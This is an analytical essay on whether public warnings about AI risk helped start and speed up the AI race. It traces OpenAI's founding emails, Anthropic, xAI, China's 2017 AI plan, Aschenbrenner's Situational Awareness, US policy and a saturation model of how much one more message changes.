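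Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn about what they would at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

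Altman's reasoning has three steps:

1. AI will be enormously consequential. He takes this for granted.
2. Nobody can stop it.
3. Google would be a bad company to get there first, so a better one should.

The warnings supplied the first step in the reasoning, that AI is dangerous. The second step was that people alarmed by AI should build it themselves, since staying out wouldn't avert the danger. Altman gave no argument for this second step. The book he had recommended didn't tell its readers to start a laboratory, and a reader who accepted the first step but rejected the second would have had a strong reason to campaign against AI development instead.

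On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". In the same email he discussed a letter calling for regulation. He thought they should release it after they got the laboratory going, when he could present it as something he had been thinking about because of the new project. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In this case the founders put off a public warning until they had entered the race.

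Musk and Altman were both interested in AI before *Superintelligence* came out or soon afterwards. Musk had already invested in DeepMind. Altman told Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The book came out in the middle of that year, so it may have given him the idea, or only a respectable reason to do something he already wanted to do.

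In 2026 Musk testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI and provided all of its initial funding, according to The Decoder. The email of 25 May weakens his claim to the idea, since Altman was the one proposing a laboratory. Money also mattered less at the start than Musk has suggested. Altman's June plan was cheap enough that he could probably have begun without a billionaire. It called for seven to ten people in a spare building, with salaries topped up by shares in Y Combinator's start-ups.

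He would have struggled to hire the same people, though. In November 2015 Musk wrote that announcing $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told the team to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He eventually gave about $38 million. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" and asked Musk whether he could add $100,000 to $200,000 a year to each person's pay.

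Most of these recruits already worked in AI. Sutskever came from Google, where he would presumably have kept building neural networks. OpenAI's founding therefore moved researchers between employers more than it brought new ones into the field. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. The announcement described a non-profit working for humanity as a whole, and Altman reported that the new staff were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The claim that AI mattered to everyone's future was partly a reason for them to change jobs.

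### Did the rival matter more than the argument?

Musk told the court that "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk said he had asked Page, who co-founded Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered it would be fine as long as the AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit.

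Musk was telling this story to win a lawsuit, and the jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But his emails from the time show the same fear of Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, by then part of Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that all three of them feared Hassabis might create one. They were writing to stop Musk from getting the same kind of control himself.

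Google was therefore the immediate cause, but its lead in AI research was frightening only to people who thought AI would decide humanity's future. Mark Zuckerberg knew as much about Google's strength as Musk did, and in 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical". Facebook had its own reasons for running a large AI laboratory and didn't need the goal of saving the world. Altman and Musk did believe AI was that important, so Google's lead looked dangerous to them and made their concern about AI more urgent. If either the belief or Google's lead had been missing, OpenAI might never have been founded, so it makes little sense to ask which mattered more.

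The rival also owed something to the warnings. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after Yudkowsky's introduction helped to get it funded.

OpenAI's founders at first hoped to avoid racing. In November 2015 Brockman wanted to enter the field as "a neutral group" and make the discussion about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Three months later Musk told him to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". By July 2017, Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI included the best results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The founders had mostly adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, though they still believed AI was dangerous.

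Warnings that reached OpenAI's founders after its launch had less effect. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that publishing powerful AI openly might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". Nobody in the exchange suggested that OpenAI should do less research.

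### Altman's compliment

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, he said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far from respectable, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

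Altman wasn't a neutral witness. His post congratulated OpenAI's best-known critic on the outcome that critic most wanted to prevent, and it reads partly as a tease. It also made Yudkowsky look responsible for OpenAI. But Altman's claim is consistent with the emails, and it is more useful as evidence because Yudkowsky had told him publicly two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. If so, Yudkowsky could have influenced the decision only through what he wrote and said to others, unlike with DeepMind, for which he made an introduction.

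Yudkowsky had already written that nobody involved in OpenAI's launch had done anything else as important, and that the net impact of their lives was their share of the launch's "huge negative impact", "plus a rounding error". He later described OpenAI's management as "noticeably worse than the pack". He agrees with Altman that founding the company mattered enormously, but thinks it was a catastrophe.

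Some of Yudkowsky's readers think he is too gloomy about his own influence. One argued that ten years earlier he had expected AGI to come from finance or a purely commercial technology company, and that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was a clear improvement. On this view, the warnings deserve credit for changing who led the race, even if they also made it start sooner. How much credit they deserve depends on whether those companies have stayed more careful than the ones they displaced. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) argues that their founding principles are giving way to "an arms race for market share".

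### Anthropic, and then xAI

Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers led by Dario Amodei left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and said they wanted to put safety first. They did not need to read an essay to learn that AI was important, because they had been building some of the largest models in the world.

The warnings had more effect on Anthropic's funding and hiring. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million. People in the AI safety community encouraged engineers to apply. A founder with Amodei's record could probably have raised money from ordinary investors in 2021, since GPT-3 had been out for a year, but those investors might have asked for a product sooner. Anthropic later took much larger sums from Amazon and Google, which had commercial reasons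 to invest.

The founders developed their case for building what they feared while they were at OpenAI. Hao reports that after GPT-2, when some colleagues worried that larger models would be more dangerous, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that careful people would have a lead and could use it to make the system safe before a reckless competitor caught up. At Anthropic, this argument became the hope of a "race to the top", in which a leading, safety-minded company sets standards that others feel pressure to match.

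A critic from within the same community thinks that these researchers acted as "moderate accelerationists". He argues that they scaled up GPT and then started a company that competed with OpenAI on capabilities, and that each of these steps lost the world more time than any of their safety work could win back. He also points to Anthropic's move from internal research towards selling models to Amazon and the military. He describes his essay as a countercase, not a balanced analysis, and his estimate of the lost time is a guess. But Anthropic's defenders need to answer his point that a lead gives a company time for safety work only if its rivals don't speed up in response.

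Warnings about AI may well have led people to found AI companies. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, opens by claiming that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, the same people would still have been scaling up models, but at one company instead of two. Anthropic's founding therefore added less to the world's ability to build AI than to the number of competitors, and in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors make the race worse.

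In July 2026, Musk acknowledged to the editor of *The Economist* that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had accelerated AI, though he hadn't intended this (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). He has described his choice since then as either being sad about it or joining the club.

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed a public call for a six-month pause in some AI development. He started xAI that same month, according to a timeline published by OpenAI (2024), and announced it in July. Kyle Kosic, one of its first employees, had come from OpenAI and said he thought "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities" (Fortune, 2023). Sam Altman had made almost the same argument about Google in 2015, and by 2023 OpenAI was one of the entities that worried people.

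This pattern could repeat without any new essay, because people who already feared AI distrusted each new company, and some of them responded by founding the next one.

### The people who stayed away

All of this evidence has a serious selection problem, because we can see the founders whom warnings drew in but not the people whom warnings put off.

The Times reporter who profiled Yudkowsky routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who tell him, somewhat sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. He meets these readers because he writes about AI companies, while readers who became frightened and took jobs in another industry have no reason to mention the story to him. Other readers went to work on safety at MIRI. They are easier to find than those who went into other industries, but they don't become famous for launching products.

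The histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can show that warnings about AI helped lead some people to found AI companies, but not that the warnings led more people to do so than they deterred. If the warnings led three able people to found AI companies and persuaded thirty equally able people not to, the public record would show only the three founders. It would look the same if the warnings had deterred nobody.

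Yudkowsky himself is a rare visible example of a person who was put off building AI. He set out to build AGI, but grew increasingly opposed to anyone trying as he thought more about the danger.

A few recruits like Altman could outweigh a large number of people who chose another career, unless one of those people would have founded a company like OpenAI. A company can usually replace an engineer who stays away, but a founder who brings together money, chips and a hundred researchers is much harder to replace.

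Another bias comes from looking only at famous companies. Google and Facebook had large AI laboratories that owed little or nothing to these warnings, and Baidu found its scaling law without them. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attributed his spending mainly to curiosity. If we counted every developer, the warnings would look like a minor reason for entering the field. They matter mostly because the few companies they helped create became so influential.

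### How fear of AI led to scaling laws

OpenAI, which published Kaplan's scaling-law paper, was founded partly in response to warnings about AI. Four of the paper's ten authors (Kaplan, Amodei, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown) later helped found Anthropic.

Safety research also gave them a reason to make models bigger. Hao writes that in 2017, one of Amodei's teams began training AI systems to follow human preferences. The team first taught a simulated figure to do backflips by having people judge which attempts looked better. Amodei then wanted a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, but OpenAI's first GPT model was too weak for that. So he and other safety researchers joined Alec Radford, its main developer, in training larger and larger versions, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Work by Amodei's teams in the same period led to the scaling laws.

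OpenAI's leaders believed in scale before anyone there published a scaling law. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas mattered most and that massive clusters of computers played "a less important role". By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he expected that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, and thought that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware. His reason was the recent success of large experiments at Google and OpenAI.

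If OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, then some of the speed-up from its scaling laws and GPT-3 was also an effect of the warnings. Adding the effect of warnings to the effect of scaling results would then count that part twice.

The size of that part depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. Baidu's earlier work suggests that the formula would have been discovered anyway, but finding someone else to bet a company on it would have been harder. Hao attributes OpenAI's willingness to its billionaire backers, Altman's talent for raising money, and a "unique ideological bent". Much of that ideology came from people who had been trying to warn the world about AI.

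## Have claims about AI's importance moved governments to race?

Governments usually take up AI later than the companies that build it, but they can spend more and do things no company can, such as banning chip sales to a rival country, making suppliers serve one project before all others, or sparing favoured firms from regulation. They also seldom explain who convinced them. Lawsuits made the emails of OpenAI's founders public, but the evidence about governments is mainly official plans, a few interviews and the dates of events. Dates can show that a claim came too late to influence a decision, but they can't show that an earlier claim did influence it.

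### A board game and a national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the best player in the world, who had written before the match that "the future belongs to AI". On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee points out in *AI Superpowers* that the plan came less than two months after Ke's last loss to AlphaGo.

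According to Quartz, two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told *The New York Times* that the defeats played a role in the plan. An article on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) called AlphaGo a second "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. The writer relied on the same two professors but made the stronger claim that the games had "galvanized" China's politicians. Neither report names the professors, so this well-known story rests largely on two anonymous advisers.

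The State Council gave other reasons in the plan, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It began with its own claim about AI's importance, that AI would "profoundly change human society and life". It then observed that the major developed countries were adopting national AI strategies and trying to seize the initiative. It also expected AI to drive economic growth and help the country cope with an ageing population. Its account of the strategic situation doesn't mention AlphaGo, but it would probably not have admitted it if a board game had influenced its industrial policy.

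China had also begun planning for AI before Ke's match. CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* is a translation of a Chinese government plan from May 2016, a year before his defeat. Officials wrote that plan to carry out a 2015 policy, which came before Lee Sedol's match. AlphaGo therefore can't have started the government's interest in AI, though it may have made the 2017 plan more ambitious.

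Domestic politics explains much of the rest. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, concluded that China's science ministry was the main force behind the plan. The ministry had been losing influence, and it linked AI to virtually every other major science programme. Creemers thought the plan was "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa. Much of it concerned problems such as the cost of healthcare and city traffic. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

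It is also doubtful that China was entering a race to AGI. The State Council's plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (roughly $150 billion) by 2030, and none of its three headline goals is to build a machine that can match people at everything. But the plan does cover military uses and calls for a "first-mover advantage", so foreign governments had some reason to see it as a challenge.

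### An essay reaches Washington

The best test of whether an essay can move a government is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published online on 4 June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, compares the purpose of the 165-page essay to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried in 1946 to warn American leaders about the Soviet threat.

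The essay's case for AI's importance depends on scaling laws. Aschenbrenner extended the trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AGI could arrive within a few years, followed soon afterwards by superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared the military consequences to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years lost 292 people while killing tens of thousands of Iraqis. He argued that superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two might be just as decisive.

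He also argued for racing on safety grounds. A two-year lead over China would give the United States time to pause and check that its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". He dismissed a treaty as unrealistic, arguing that any government worried enough to sign one would also understand how much it could gain by cheating.

Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media. By August, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) had disputed its forecasts on Lawfare, a website about national security law. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, thought it was "the document some general or national security person is going to read" before demanding action. Goldman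 doesn't name any official who changed a decision because of it.

The essay had a clearer effect on investors. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at the same time, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund mostly trades shares in existing companies, such as chip makers and power suppliers. These trades may make it slightly cheaper for those companies to raise money, but they don't create a new AI laboratory.

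### The call for a Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay, a body that advises Congress on China made a proposal much like Aschenbrenner's forecast. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

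The report was current to 11 October 2024, late enough to have been influenced by Aschenbrenner's essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme might work, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before it "hit the mainstream" with the essay. Altman had proposed a private "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015.

The commission's recommendation doesn't cite the essay, however, and one commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues himself. He argued that the United States should assume that China might surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner, but he wasn't asked about him.

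Others in Washington had reached a similar position before *Situational Awareness* appeared. In May 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the country to devote its collective efforts to winning the AGI race. It also wanted public discussion of AGI not to "predominantly focus on the risks". *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a summary of the think tank's report, concludes that the essay was probably influential but that mainstream policy discussions were already heading the same way.

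The essay probably made the commission's proposal easier to take seriously, but no document or testimony proves it. The essay may have influenced the commission's goal more than its sense of rivalry with China. The commissioners were already worried about China, as their job requires, but their call for a crash programme aimed at AGI was new.

Their evidence about China was weak. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). A journalist who went through the full report of almost 800 pages found nothing to support Helberg's claim and only a handful of references to AGI, all in the parts recommending that America pursue it. Kuiken's argument doesn't need such evidence, because Kuiken argued that officials should assume the worst. But if officials in Beijing reasoned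 the same way, each country would race regardless of what the other was doing.

Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken first responded, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", though he acknowledged that there were risks. He had heard the warning and still reasoned within what Karnofsky calls the competition frame.

### What did Aschenbrenner expect to move governments?

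In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected further leaps in capability, huge AI revenues and perhaps a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems, to bring this about, rather than essays alone. He expected the same leaps to alert the Chinese Communist Party to AGI's importance. He insisted that his main claim was descriptive, but he also called the project the only sane option, which makes his forecast hard to distinguish from advice.

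His main historical example supports his view. In 1939 Albert Einstein, the most famous scientist alive, signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. The government formed a committee, but Enrico Fermi, one of the world's leading nuclear physicists, got only $6,000 for his research. The committee then ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter, and it required new technical evidence.

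The response to *Situational Awareness* has also fallen well short of what the essay describes. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of the essay, found that most of its political prescriptions had gone unfulfilled or been reversed. The AI laboratories hadn't merged into a national project, and the government had loosened its controls on chip exports. Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed yet, though.

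### DeepSeek and the American response

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the leading American systems despite the company's limited funding and restricted access to American chips. The release was both a technical demonstration and a rival's move. Many commentators called it another Sputnik moment, this time for the United States. Share prices fell sharply a week later, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

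Officials mostly used R1 to support what they already wanted. When Axios asked whether R1 had increased his sense of urgency, Kuiken repeated the argument he had made to the commission before R1 existed. His fellow commissioner Randall Schriver called the timing "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter export controls.

Schriver's answer suggests that a government that falls behind can try to slow its rival down, whereas a company can only speed up. Tighter controls might have slowed the race overall, though they might also have made the two countries more hostile to each other. Washington didn't stay committed to tighter controls for long after R1, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists their loosening among the reversals.

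R1 also did not cause the most important AI order of that month. On 23 January, only three days after the release and before the market panic, Trump made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order continued his administration's repeal of President Biden's earlier order. The administration had already chosen its direction, though DeepSeek may have made the new policy easier to defend.

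### From dominance to "Super Intelligence"

Much of that direction predates the Trump administration. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces it to Biden's officials, who restricted chip exports to China, supported the construction of data centres and, in an October 2024 memorandum, made AI a matter of national security. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was arguing for this mix of economic and security policy in April 2023, more than a year before *Situational Awareness*. Trump removed many of the conditions that Biden's policies had placed on companies.

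Companies encouraged both administrations. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the government didn't support it, and later argued that letting AI companies train on copyrighted work was essential to national security. These messages combined claims about AI's importance with requests, and the people making them had far better access to officials than an essayist usually does.

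On 29 September 2026, technology leaders met at the White House, where six companies signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

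Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies were to use the new name in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The legal definition of AI stayed the same, so agencies now have to use the new name even for modest software.

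The order is a government message about AI's importance, issued long after that government had decided to promote AI. It may still influence other countries, whose officials now see the United States describe all of its AI as superintelligence. It probably has little effect on the six companies, because they were already investing as fast as they could.

Other governments have entered the race by funding their own AI. The European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, and in February 2025 President Macron announced investment pledges of around €110 billion for France. The AI Now Institute notes that Nvidia, which sells the chips, coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce its own AI. Nvidia's campaign to promote the idea came before these announcements, but so did ChatGPT, the American export controls and European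 worries about depending on American companies, so the timing doesn't show which of these led to the funding.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think that companies and hawks are creating the race they claim to describe. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of an arms race with China wins American companies government support and makes any attempt to hold them accountable look like help for China. Opponents of a federal privacy law and of antitrust reforms in 2022 had already argued that such measures would help China, long before anyone in Congress was discussing AGI.

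Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how such talk could affect China. AI companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. Chinese leaders can hear this too, and if they believe it, they have a strong reason to do whatever they can to catch up or to stop the Americans, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips or even by invading Taiwan, which makes most of them. American hawks can then cite China's response as proof that they were right. Werner thinks companies talk this way partly because competition with China is almost the only argument that wins support from both American parties.

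Her evidence is stronger for a Chinese reaction to American policy than to American talk. She points out that China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials for making chips, and announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. Both followed American restrictions on chip exports, which would have hurt Chinese companies even if nobody had talked about superintelligence. The fund was also China's third such fund in a decade. Talk could still have mattered indirectly, by helping American officials justify the restrictions.

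Critics make a similar complaint about Aschenbrenner. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much research on AI risk, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's story of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson worried that people who wanted to accelerate AI whatever the consequences would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

The record mostly supports the usual reply that states compete for power and trade whatever essayists write, at least as an explanation of why the US and China compete over AI at all. China's planners wanted growth and independence from foreign technology, and American officials were restricting trade with China for reasons that went well beyond AI. The reply explains less well why some officials now want AGI in particular, and want it quickly, since countries also compete over steel and solar panels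 but don't usually propose a Manhattan Project to make them.

### Is it in a country's interest to race?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes an assumption that both sides of this argument tend to share, that a country which cares only about itself should race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she separates what people are doing from what it would benefit them to do. If chess champions play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, that doesn't make the event a chess tournament. Similarly, many people are building AI as fast as they can, but this doesn't prove that going fast is the best choice, even for someone who is selfish.

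She compares them to cities hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn which by watching others pull theirs in.

An invented example shows what her argument depends on. Suppose a government values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at some number in between, v. If it holds back, there is a 10% chance of disaster, and otherwise it has a 40% chance of winning. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 60%, but so does the risk of disaster, to either 20% or 40%. The expected value of each choice is

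(1 − chance of disaster) × (chance of winning + chance of losing × v)

| Value of the rival's success, v | Hold back | Race, 20% risk of disaster | Race, 40% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

With the smaller risk, racing is better as long as v is below about 0.55. Above that, the government minds a rival's success too little for the extra risk to be worth taking. With the larger risk, racing is worse unless the government considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, in which case racing and not racing are equally good. A message that makes a rival's victory sound intolerable lowers v, which makes racing look better. A message about danger raises the estimated risk, which makes racing look worse. A message that says only that AI will be enormously powerful could have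 either effect.

Her comparison is imperfect because a Trojan horse mainly harms the city that lets it in, whereas an AI system that escapes control could harm everyone. Holding back therefore protects a country less if its rival races anyway. But this objection treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Grace warns against this assumption because people who make it give up on persuading their rivals not to race and feel justified in imposing very large risks on everyone else.

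Her argument also affects how much the messages matter. If racing were the best choice whatever anyone believed about the risks, governments would eventually work that out themselves, and an essay could at most make them start sooner. But officials have to get their estimates from somewhere if the best choice depends on uncertain estimates of the danger and of how bad a rival's victory would be. Kuiken based his on an assumption about China that he didn't think should wait for evidence.

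## Is the belief already so widespread that one more message changes little?

Some people who publish AI forecasts accept that claims about AI's importance may once have drawn companies into the race. But they argue that another essay won't change the mind of anyone who could afford to enter, because all of them have heard the claim by now. This argument assumes saturation, meaning that nearly everyone able to enter the race already believes AI is important.

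### The arithmetic of saturation

The argument can be written as a formula:

expected new entrants = N × (1 − s) × p × q

N is the number of actors capable of entering, and s is the share of them who are already convinced. The message convinces an unconvinced actor with probability p, and a newly convinced actor enters with probability q. Suppose N is 1,000, p is 1% and q is 5%.

| Already convinced | Left to convince | Newly convinced | Expected new entrants |
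|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

It takes about two messages to bring in an entrant when 10% are convinced, and about 40 when 95% are. The effect of each message is 18 times smaller at 95%, and that ratio holds for any values of p and q, provided they are the same in both cases.

The chance that a message convinces an unconvinced person probably falls as the belief spreads, because the people who are still unconvinced have usually heard the claim before and rejected it. Suppose a message has a 20% chance of convincing each of 500 receptive people and a 1% chance of convincing each of 500 stubborn ones. The first message convinces about 105 people. Before the eleventh, about 506 are still unconvinced, but most of them are stubborn, so it convinces only about 15. The twenty-first convinces about five, although more than 400 people still don't believe the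 claim. One more message can therefore change little even if a survey finds many doubters.

The other terms could rise or fall. Someone convinced in 2026 can point to products that customers pay for, which should make entry more likely, but competing with the leading developers costs far more than in 2020. The formula also treats all actors as equal. If the last 50 actors include a large government, convincing that government could matter more than convincing the other 49.

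Even a message that convinces someone may do so only a little sooner than something else would have. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) lists 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, or about one every five weeks. If the next release would have convinced an investor anyway, an essay that convinces them first brings their decision forward by only a few weeks. Most releases don't change any given person's mind, so the essay probably brings the decision forward by longer than that, but the difference should be smaller than it was in 2020, when persuasive demonstrations were rare.

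The formula leaves out the companies that are already racing. A message could persuade them to spend more without adding a single entrant.

### Common in 2020, secret until 2023?

People have relied on the saturation argument before, and we can check how it turned out. Two months after the GPT-3 paper, Andy Jones warned in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that companies could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful than any that existed. He thought that within months GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times as large at Google, Facebook and similar companies.

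When a moderator of the forum where Jones posted the essay decided to promote it, a reader asked why the moderator didn't consider it an information hazard. The moderator replied that the view was already reasonably common among people in machine learning, so it would make little difference if slightly fewer of them held it. The moderator also expected the promotion to reach mainly readers who cared about safety, and noted that the essay had already spread to other sites.

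A 2023 essay, *Just Pivot to AI*, gives a conflicting history. It says that the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making existing kinds of model bigger is enough to reach very powerful AI, remained a secret even though the evidence was public. According to the essay, Meta's AI researchers took the idea seriously only after ChatGPT. The writer had thought it unethical to do anything that might convince more people while the secret lasted, but no longer objected to working on AI projects now that it was "pretty much out".

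The view can't have been both common in 2020 and a secret until 2023 among the same people. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the moderator meant researchers and the later essay was about the companies that employed them. Google's and Meta's researchers were asking for much larger models soon after GPT-3, but their executives didn't commit to the idea until ChatGPT threatened their business. Jones's forecast failed for the same reason, and neither company started a project 100 times the size of GPT-3 within months. The belief may have been as common as the moderator said, but not yet among the people who controlled the money.

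The 2023 declaration also came too early. Its writer expected AI companies to keep convincing important doubters, soon including governments, which implies that some capable actors were still unconvinced. An American commission later called for an AGI project, and Europe later planned AI gigafactories. Those decisions had several possible causes, but they show that some governments had not yet entered the race in 2023.

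Both the moderator and the 2023 writer also wanted to do something that they could justify if the belief was already widespread. That doesn't make them wrong, but people in that position are likely to notice those around them who are already convinced and overlook everyone else.

### The rush that one forecaster feared

The third claim comes from someone who had published an influential result and then looked for any harm it had done. On 19 March 2025, METR released *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced a new way to measure AI progress. The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The time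 horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In its announcement *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR extended this trend to predict that in under five years, AI agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. An investor could read that as a reason to hurry.

Ben West, the paper's corresponding author, had worried about this before publication, but said on 13 April that his fears didn't seem to have come true. He was replying to a comment below Holly Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), a post arguing that people spend too much time debating when AGI will arrive. The commenter had asked why anyone concerned about safety would tell investors that AGI was close, since they would probably "rush to invest briefcases full of cash".

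West gave two reasons. First, he thought very few people sincerely expect AGI soon without being frightened by it. Those who seem relaxed usually mean that AI companies will multiply their revenue by 100 within five years, not that they will be able to set up a global totalitarian state. Second, venture capitalists who believe the revenue version mostly want to fund start-ups that build products on other companies' models, and almost none manage enough money to invest in the large laboratories. In terms of the formula, West was saying that his paper had convinced some people, but that q was close to zero for those who contacted him, at least for building frontier models.

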